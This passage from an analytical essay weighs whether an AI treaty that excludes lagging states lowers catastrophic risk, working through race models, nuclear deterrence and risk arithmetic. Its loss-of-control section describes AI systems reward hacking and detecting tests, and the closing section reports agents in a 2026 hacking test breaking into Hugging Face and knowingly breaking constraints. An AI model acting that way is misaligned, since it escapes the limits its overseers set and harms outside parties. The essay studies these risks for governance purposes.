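Emery-Xu and colleagues add that leads could start to compound. Rivals now replicate most AI achievements within months, but a sufficiently advanced system might generate insights that speed up the next one, while customers and their data move to the firm with the best product. Hatz found that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. This breadth of use also makes a plateau less likely, because a government that had all the AI it needed for its security would still want more for its economy, and its rival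 couldn't easily tell the two motives apart.

Some formal work assumes that there is no plateau. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so the thousandth unit of capability adds as much security as the first. The model shows that two such states will choose less safety than would be best for the world, but it cannot show whether the pressure to race would ease, because its formula has no level at which either state has enough. A similar formula for warheads in the 1980s would have missed the reason START was possible, which was that both sides already had enough.

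### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and one state is six months ahead. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader's systems are 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower's. If the leader starts at 100 on some scale, the follower is at about 35. A year later they are at 800 and about 283. The ratio hasn't changed, but the absolute gap has grown eightfold.

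The loss from pausing to test doesn't change over time either. A leader that pauses for a month of extra testing while its rival continues sees its advantage fall by about 16%, from 2.8 to 2.4, and it would lose as much at any later stage. A nuclear power that delayed a new missile by a month in 1985 gave up practically nothing. If both states care about the ratio between them, the incentive to skip the month of testing never declines, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find non-proliferation insufficient in this case.

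A doubling time of four months is realistic for 2026, though with large reservations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months, where length is the time a skilled person would take. At that rate, a six-month lead means completing tasks 2.7 times as long. The underlying measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that, for tasks completed half the time, the doubling time was 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. At those rates, the same lead would mean completing tasks 4.1 or 1.8 times as long.

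METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models whose horizon exceeds 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. A system that can handle tasks twice as long does not give its owner twice the military power. The example shows how a steady exponential behaves, and a lead could be worth more or less than it implies. If AI helped the leader shorten its doubling time to three months while the follower stayed at four, the ratio would double within a year, from 2.8 to 5.7.

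A constant ratio can also lose its value. In 1968 the United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, a slightly bigger advantage than the one in this example, but it could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Relative numbers had stopped mattering much because the weaker side had enough warheads for its purpose. The question for AI is whether a state that is behind can also have enough capability for its purpose.

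### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with nuclear weapons can stay secure even if a rival is ahead in AI. His essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) applies this argument to superintelligence as well as AGI. He reasons that nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not given it any noticeable power to make the Kim regime stop its nuclear programme. Fearon expects that AI would not give it that power either, even if it made the American economy many times larger.

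A state could overturn deterrence only with AI that let it either destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one blow or block nearly every weapon sent in reply. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and hit them all at about the same time. It would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, so the attacker could not estimate its chances well. Some illustrative arithmetic supports him. If the defender has 200 separate hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. At 99.9% it rises to 82%, but the defender can add decoys.

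That calculation considers each weapon separately, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable many at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems and that AI-based intelligence work could reveal where missiles and submarines are. Fearon replies that states can isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now. The damage to the command system would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. A state facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country or place them in the sea near its ports.

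Fearon is more dismissive of scenarios in which AI can do anything that physics allows. He says that no policy could protect against such powers, and that it would make little sense to race for them, since nobody could trust even their own government to hold them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think uncertainty about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is inescapable. They suggest that people speculating about this may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can be confident Fearon is right about the most advanced systems, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

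*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the opposite view to Fearon's. In its model, the first state to get an AGI that obeys it dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and neither state gains any safety by waiting. This is a very strong assumption for the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and, if Fearon is right, the loser could still threaten the winner's cities. The model fits better if AI can disarm a nuclear power, or if the states are competing for something that nuclear threats cannot protect.

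If Fearon is right, the military value of an AI lead has a ceiling even if AI keeps improving. A lead might still help a state take marginal territory, and he mentions that China might use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan. But it would not let either country conquer the other, which removes the most powerful reason for gambling on an unsafe system.

Nuclear deterrence would not necessarily stop an AI race. It protected both superpowers in the 1970s, and they raced anyway. AI could also restart the nuclear race. Fearon expects a state whose second strike looks weaker to respond with more weapons or different ones, and he points to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defences. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike might make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon takes no position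 on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument covers the motive for racing but not how dangerous the race would be.

### Leads that leak, and systems good enough to keep

A lead is also worth less if the rival can steal the technology behind it. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Abiri concludes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that AI leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for them, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. In the example above, theft that shortened the follower's delay from six months to one would cut the leader's advantage from 2.8 to about 1.2.

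If a rival could steal the results, racing would be a poor investment for a government that understood the risk. But a state with more chips could keep an advantage even after its model and methods were stolen, because it would still have more data centres to run them. A government might also respond to theft by racing harder, particularly if it believed a tipping point was near. And if China could steal a frontier model, perhaps an excluded state could too, in which case the treaty would also be less able to limit the spread of these models.

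Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a more hopeful way for an AI race to level off. It depends on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Researchers might find alignment hard at first and later solve it for some class of systems. A state that already had advanced AI of that class would then have little reason to build anything outside it for a modest gain in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation could be sufficient in that case.

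How modest the gain must be depends on how close the race is. Suppose that staying within the safe class reduces a developer's capability by 10%. If capability doubles every four months, that equals a delay of about eighteen days, which a state six months ahead could easily accept. If the reduction were 65%, the leader's safe system would be no better than the follower's, and the leader would have to choose between its lead and its safety. Even a 10% reduction would matter to the follower, which has no lead to give up.

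Both states would also have to agree on which systems belonged to the safe class. They could still race within that class, and such a race would be much less likely to end in loss of control, but it would not reduce the risk of misuse. Rendall and colleagues warn that an initially aligned system might not stay aligned, especially when competing with powerful misaligned ones, and that apparent success could make governments complacent.

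### Signs that would separate the cases

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The most direct evidence of whether a small lead in AI does this would come from contests between systems of different ages. Evaluators could set an attacking model against a cyber defence run by a model six months older, and repeat the contest with each generation. If the newer model won less often over time, leads would be losing value, at least in that field. A steady or rising success rate would support Stafford and Trager.

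Scores on many tests bunch together as models approach full marks, so the gap between leader and follower can close in percentage points while the follower remains just as many months behind. Abiri's figures show such a narrowing, but Finke, writing later, still put China about seven months behind, which is a factor of 3.4 at a four-month doubling time. If the delay shrank towards weeks, that would support the argument from copying, whereas a longer delay would suggest that leads had begun to compound.

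Developers' choices would show whether a safe class exists. They could report how much capability they lose by using only systems whose behaviour they can check. If that loss stayed small and leading firms regularly passed over stronger systems they trusted less, the incentive to take risks would be declining, as Emery-Xu and colleagues hope. If nuclear submarines stayed hidden and arsenals stayed the same size, that would support Fearon's argument, while a rush to build new delivery systems would suggest that governments had stopped trusting their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

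Governments may not believe such evidence even when it is good. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is approaching. Belief in the missile gap lasted until the United States could count Soviet missiles by satellite. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI in that way and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so officials in Washington or Beijing could keep preparing for a rival's breakthrough long after a lead had stopped being worth much.

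## How much risk two racers take compared with many

If a lead in AI keeps its value, the United States and China will still have a reason to trade safety for speed. A two-tier treaty would leave fewer states making that trade, and formal models of technology races give some idea of how much this would reduce the risk. In one version of the best-known model, a race among five teams ends in disaster 83% of the time, and a race between two teams 67% of the time. The difference seems encouraging, but the 67% figure is for any two teams, and a treaty would let the two strongest continue.

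### A race won by skill or by carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.3 causes a disaster 70% of the time. The losers build nothing and so do no harm.

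The value of µ determines how much capability matters relative to giving up safety. When µ is 1, giving up safety altogether helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. When µ is 4, that advantage helps four times as much as giving up safety.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

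Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

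The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the runner-up to cut its own safety to win, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For example, with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, but its expected payoff would be 0.1, the same as if it let the leader win.

If µ is 1, the gap between the best two of n teams averages 1/(n + 1), which is 1/6 for five teams and 1/3 for two. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the expected risk of disaster is 5/6 for five teams and 2/3 for two. At an enmity of 0.5, the risks are about 67% and 42%. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 among five teams therefore reduces the risk about as much as removing three of them at random.

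Racing also harms the racers. *Racing to the Precipice* values a team's prospects by its own success and its rivals', and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) turns this into an expected payoff. At an enmity of 1, each of five teams can expect 1/30, because it has one chance in five of winning and the winner has one chance in six of avoiding disaster. If all five chose full safety, each could expect 1/5, six times as much, but no team can gain by being careful alone.

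### What the teams know about one another

The formula changes if each team knows only its own capability, x. A team that cuts its safety a little gains only if some rival would otherwise have just beaten it, and takes an extra risk whenever it would have won anyway. Capable teams would usually have won anyway, so they can afford more care. More rivals make it likelier that one of them is close. The resulting safety level is

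s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.16 against four rivals and 0.4 against one.

In a third case, the teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues think this resembles AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each team then chooses the smaller of µ/(en) and 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when µ is 1.

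| What each team knows | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capabilities | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| Only its own | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| No capabilities | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout. Armstrong and colleagues make the broader claim in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know. In the table, however, teams at an enmity of 0.5 take less risk when they know all capabilities than when they know only their own, an exception the researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper.

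Secrecy is safer when skill matters more. If µ is 4 and enmity is 1, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a risk of about 8%, compared with 23% if all capabilities are public. With secrecy, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. If capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks whenever the runner-up is close in capability.

### Excluding the teams at the back

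Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a two-tier treaty, but their model implies that excluding the states that are behind would not change the risk if all capabilities are public. In that case, the leader's safety depends only on enmity and its lead over the runner-up, and neither changes when the third, fourth and fifth teams leave. If five teams ran an average risk of 83%, the two that remained after the treaty would still run a risk of 83%.

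For example, suppose that five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and that enmity is 1. The top two teams are 0.1 apart, so the risk is 90%. Excluding the bottom three would leave the risk at 90%. Excluding only the runner-up would widen the gap at the top to 0.4 and cut the risk to 60%. Halving enmity with all five teams still racing would cut it to 80%.

The risk for two teams in the table is lower because two teams picked at random are usually not the best two. If three of five teams leave at random, the best two both remain only one time in ten. The average capability gap between the remaining two is twice that between the original top two, which accounts for the entire reduction in risk when capabilities are public.

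On this reasoning, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is more promising than a treaty that lets China continue, because it would hold back the runner-up. But the calculation holds enmity constant, and China might find an American victory harder to accept if the United States had won by denying it chips. If enmity doubled, the gap between the two countries would also have to double to keep the leader as safe as before.

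Excluding a third team can help once the top two teams become less hostile to each other. Suppose the runner-up is 0.1 behind the leader and the third team is 0.15 behind, and every team has an enmity of 1. The runner-up limits the leader's safety to 0.1, and the third team makes no difference. If the top two then halve the enmity between them, the runner-up's limit rises to 0.2, but the third team, still at an enmity of 1, would overtake if the leader went above 0.15. Excluding the third team would let the leader go to 0.2. This too is a deduction, since Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but it suggests that exclusion works better combined with reduced hostility between the top two than as a substitute for it.

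### Exclusion when nobody is sure who is ahead

When capabilities are hidden, each extra rival is one more team that might be just behind. A treaty that removed three of five teams of unknown strength would leave each remaining team with one unknown rival, and the risk would fall from 83% to 67% at an enmity of 1, or from 72% to 56% at an enmity of 0.5. If nobody knew any capabilities, including their own, the treaty could not target the weakest teams for removal, and the fall in risk would be larger.

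The benefit disappears if the two remaining teams know that they were the best of the five. Each then knows that its rival outperformed three other teams and is probably strong. For any level y below a team's own capability, the chance that this rival is weaker than y is proportional to y⁴, as was the chance that all four original rivals were weaker than y. The team therefore has as much reason to skimp on safety as before, and its best safety level is still x/(4e + 1), the formula for five teams.

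Secrecy thus makes exclusion useful only if there is real doubt about which states are close to the lead. A government might fear a hidden programme in a third country, for instance, and a treaty with good inspections could remove that fear. There is less doubt about the leaders, because capabilities are at least roughly public. Finke could estimate the gap between American and Chinese models, and few people would expect an unknown state to overtake both.

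In this model, excluding teams at random could slightly raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 0.5% for five teams and 2% for two, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. A treaty that kept the known leaders would avoid this increase.

### Races that luck can decide

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

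exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if it is 10, and more than 99% if it is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, which confirms the earlier formula.

Luck makes cutting safety less worthwhile and changes the effect of information. A state competes less when it learns it is far behind, but cuts safety sharply when it learns its rival is close. In simulations with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6, and safer when m was lower.

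The atomic bomb project shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. It greatly increased its spending and eventually went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An AI race might follow the same course if developers could predict what the next large investment would achieve.

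Emery-Xu and colleagues use the NPT to illustrate how states behave when they know they are far behind. Most countries able to build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, were unwilling to risk a race they had little chance of winning. North Korea was an exception, which they attribute to its high enmity. This supports the deduction about laggards, since a treaty gains little by excluding states that would have held back anyway. The support is weak because the NPT also offered its members nuclear technology and exposed violators to retaliation, so their restraint wasn't due only to knowing they were behind.

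Luck also gives a laggard some chance of winning, so excluding it removes a real competitor. In a model by the economist Li Gan (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 2.5. If two labs are level and a third is a year behind, the third still has a 17% chance of the prize. If it is three years behind, its chance is about 3%. A treaty that excluded only states several years behind would therefore remove little competition, even if luck mattered as much as it does in this model.

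### Equal competitors in Gan's model

Reducing the number of racers appears to help much more in Gan's model. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on building stronger AI models. Arriving early improves its odds of winning the prize, but faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. The table shows the results for an illustrative scenario covering the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field.

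| Who sets the pace | Share of computing power spent on stronger models | Length of the period, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Going from five labs to two cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, from 81% to 53%. A common rule that bound the remaining two would cut it by another 47 points. But all the labs in this comparison are equally capable. A two-tier treaty that kept the two leaders would remove only laggards, so it would reduce the risk by less.

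Part of the fall also comes from Gan's assumption that, at any given pace, the total danger is the same for two labs as for five. Each lab in a larger group therefore causes a smaller share of the danger and has less reason to slow down. Gan also gives a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger however many others there are. With the scenario's values, a lab in that version would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 7.5% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 7.5% when there are five. The incentive to race is therefore as strong against one equal rival as against four. The total danger still rises with the number of labs, because each adds its own.

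These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that three labs race at the assumed pace. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. In the model, the labs also set their research share once and never react to their rivals, which is a serious simplification for a contest that lasts years.

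### Two states deciding whether to accelerate

A two-tier treaty that worked perfectly would leave two states facing each other, and economists often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a nuclear example. Building weapons costs 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing.

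Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examine when AI fits this pattern. In their model, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

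(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with an expected 50 when they could have had 60.

If c is 30, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 60 by doing the same and 46 by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 30 by accelerating too and 14 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the countries need some way to reassure each other.

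That need for reassurance depends on assuming that the first country to accelerate causes all the danger and the second adds none. If the second country's acceleration lowered both countries' payoffs by another 30, each would do best to hold back whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues recognise that such a loss would change the game. It would make restraint much easier to keep up, so it matters a good deal whether a second reckless developer adds as much danger as the first.

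They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Let c be 10 again, and let each country earn 3 a round if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 5 if it alone accelerates. The agreement holds if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round but collapses if the chance is 70%. When AGI is imminent, a country that breaks the agreement may win before the other can respond. The other country must also notice the breach before it can retaliate.

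The RAND model has only two players, so it can't measure the effect of excluding others. In the model's terms, exclusion would have to change A, B or x to change the game between the United States and China. A state with no real prospect of coming first has little effect on those values, so removing it leaves the two countries in the same game.

The result also depends on which moves the model allows. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the same two countries and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

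### How enmity between two states could fall

The difference between A and B in the RAND model has much the same effect as enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. States may already be rivals. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Or losing may in itself do a state great harm. Even bitter rivals have little reason to neglect safety when developing the next fighter jet, because coming second would hardly weaken them.

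If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, losing the AI race would harm a nuclear power less, so enmity would be lower even if relations were no warmer. But Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

For two teams with public capabilities and µ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. At 0.25 the risk is 23%, and even at 0.1 it is about 10%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a highly decisive race can come close to its maximum risk even when enmity is low, so modest improvements in relations may do little to reduce the risk in such a race.

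To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one kind of technology. The equivalence between halving enmity and removing three random teams helps compare the two effects within Armstrong's model. But nobody has a scale for measuring enmity between Washington and Beijing, so diplomats can't use the equivalence to decide how much effort to spend on each.

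### Assumptions behind the deduction about laggards

The absolute risks depend heavily on µ, which nobody knows for AI. If µ is 4 instead of 1, the risks with public capabilities and an enmity of 1 fall from 83% and 67% to about 45% and 23%. The deduction doesn't depend on µ, but it requires public capabilities, equal enmity and a race that the highest score always wins. It also assumes that a close race is the most dangerous kind.

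*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) partly supports this last assumption. It examines how the decision to race depends on the gap between two states and how much harm a catastrophe would do. When the states are almost level, fear of the rival's first-mover advantage tends to make both race, even if they expect the race to end badly. A clear frontrunner that fears catastrophe may pause, because it is likely to win anyway.

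A wide gap between racers can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the shared risk between highly adversarial competitors can fall when the laggard catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low. Holding China back might then increase the risk, which weakens the case for a treaty that excludes the runner-up.

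Risk also depends on whether racers can respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that developers in the 2016 version of the Armstrong model can't do this because they choose only once. In its own model, firms facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't reliably observe whether rivals have stopped, each waits for the others to stop first. Secrecy made some one-off races safer, but here it makes stopping together harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. It finds that tied firms both pause when their capabilities are only slightly above the safe level, but race when they are far beyond it. If the danger is low enough, the firms never settle into a permanent joint slowdown.

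Perhaps the assumption that matters most for exclusion is that the losers of the race cause no disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by letting both states run risky tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care and the race becomes more dangerous. Excluding a laggard would remove the risk from its tests, even if the laggard had no chance of winning.

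*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence that laggards behave recklessly, since people who fell behind in its short, stylised race made more unsafe choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and players risked only their own payoffs, not a shared catastrophe. If governments behave the same way, states that know they are losing may not become as cautious as the NPT example suggests, and there would be more reason for a treaty to stop them from developing dangerous systems.

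## Which dangers exclusion removes and which it leaves

A treaty that keeps a state from developing advanced AI removes the danger from that state's own projects. How much safer this makes the world depends on who is most likely to cause a catastrophe. Excluding everyone else does little if the main danger comes from American and Chinese laboratories, but it could help a great deal, for as long as exclusion holds, if the danger comes from terrorists or from careless developers in many countries.

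### Four dangers and who would cause them

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish four catastrophes: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lasting rule of a harmful regime. They rate each danger under several possible futures, two of which help in judging exclusion. In "Light-Touch", governments regulate AI companies only lightly and very capable models spread. In "US National Project", which is the extreme case of exclusion because it leaves only one permitted state, the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development everywhere.

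| Danger | Who would cause it | Light-Touch | US National Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers of the most capable systems | High | High |
| Misuse | Anyone who can obtain a dangerous system | High | Low |
| War | Governments of rival powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting harmful rule | Whoever controls the strongest systems | Medium | High |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a universal halt, and apply to an American project that no other state has agreed to. A two-tier treaty that also permitted China would differ in important ways, but the same pattern is plausible: exclusion does most against misuse, does little about loss of control, and could make the other two dangers worse.

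The risk of losing control of AI comes mostly from how developers train it. As Rendall and colleagues explain, developers reward a system for behaviour they take as a sign of what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once it is in use. Leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. An American laboratory would face all these problems even if no other country had an AI industry.

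Exclusion would still close some reckless projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Closing such a programme reduces the risk only if it could have built something dangerous, and few of the 72 can have had the computing power for that.

Many more people could cause a disaster through misuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few want to destroy a city, and in that world they would be enough to wreck civilisation. Exclusion helps by keeping dangerous tools away from most of these people.

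Exclusion may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk that they devastate civilisation by only about 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everybody, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere within several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed falls within a small part of that range.

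The same reasoning applies to the number of people with access. Suppose a treaty confined a dangerous system to the populations of the United States and China, about a fifth of humanity. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, cutting access by a factor of five would reduce the risk by roughly 12 to 23%. Confining the system to a few thousand vetted people would remove nearly all of the risk. The rules on access inside the permitted states therefore matter more for preventing terrorism than which states are permitted. Exclusion also doesn't stop a permitted government from misusing AI, for instance by automating the surveillance of its citizens.

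War between the leading states needs only two governments with the means and a strong motive. Bostrom points out that the dangerous group might consist of just two superpowers, in which case keeping the technology from everyone else leaves the danger in place. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

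Exclusion could raise the risk of war in two ways. First, enforcing the ban might mean threatening a state that breaks it. Second, Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, as the "dead hand" system did to the Soviet Union. Russia would be in that position if a treaty shut it out of advanced AI while its rivals kept developing it.

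Exclusion most directly increases the last danger, concentration of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that entrusting advanced AI to a subset of nations would almost unavoidably create a stratified international system. Compensating the excluded states with access to AI services would soften the economic effect, but they would still depend on suppliers who could cut them off. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States as well as abroad. Including China among the permitted states avoids a monopoly by one state but does not protect citizens of either country from their own government.

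### Adding up the risk

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on who carries the risk. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and assume that these chances are independent. The world escapes only if every developer does, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The table applies this to two leaders and eight followers, with invented percentages. In the leader-heavy case, each leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and each follower 1%. In the follower-heavy case, each leader has a 1% chance and each follower 3%.

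| Policy | Leader-heavy case | Follower-heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 25% | 23% |
| Exclude the followers | 19% | 2% |
| Halve each leader's risk | 17% | 22% |
| Do both | 10% | 1% |

The total risk without a treaty is nearly the same in both cases, so a government could not choose between the policies from an estimate of the total alone. Excluding the followers removes about a quarter of the risk in the leader-heavy case and more than nine-tenths of it in the follower-heavy case. If each leader carries a 10% risk and each follower more than about 1.3%, exclusion reduces the total risk more than halving the leaders' risk would. Excluding followers can therefore be justified even if each is much safer than a leader, provided there are enough of them.

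These sums assume that exclusion leaves the leaders' own risk unchanged. In the leader-heavy case, exclusion would do more harm than good if it raised each leader's risk from 10% to above 13.5%, for instance by making the remaining contest more bitter. A ban that works only partly could also backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with restricted computing power and serious security fears may be less willing to accept a "safety tax", the extra time and lost performance that come with making a system safe. If all eight followers carried on in secret and each one's risk doubled to 2%, the total risk would rise from 25% to 31%.

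The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that almost all modern AI systems rely on the same set of machine learning algorithms, so a flaw that defeats one developer's precautions may defeat everyone's. In the extreme version of the leader-heavy case, both leaders would fail together and followers would fail only when the leaders did. The total risk would be 10% with or without the followers, so excluding them would not reduce it. Halving the leaders' risk would cut the total to 5%.

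### A loss of control at a leading laboratory

An incident in 2026 gives some support to the leader-heavy case. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rendall and colleagues cite a brief independent investigation that METR published in August, OpenAI's own technical report, and an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

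Excluding other states would not have prevented this incident, since every two-tier proposal would permit the United States to continue. Still, the incident is weak evidence about whether leading developers pose more risk than followers. It fell far short of a catastrophe, and it happened in a test that called for hacking, so it is weaker evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary work. A leading laboratory also runs many more agents than a small one, and the public knows about this case because outsiders investigated and published. A smaller developer might have a similar failure and never notice. Comparing leaders with followers would require the number of such incidents at each developer, adjusted for how many agents it ran and how capable they were.

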